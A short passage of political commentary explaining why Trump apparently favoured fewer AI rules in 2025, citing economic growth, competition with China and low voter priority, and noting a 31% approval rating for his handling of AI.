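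Trump probably wanted fewer rules because of economic growth and competition with China, and AI's low priority among voters explains why he could expect little political backlash in 2025. His policy still did not match what most people wanted on safety. His handling of AI had 31% approval, which suggests that most of the public did not share his priorities.
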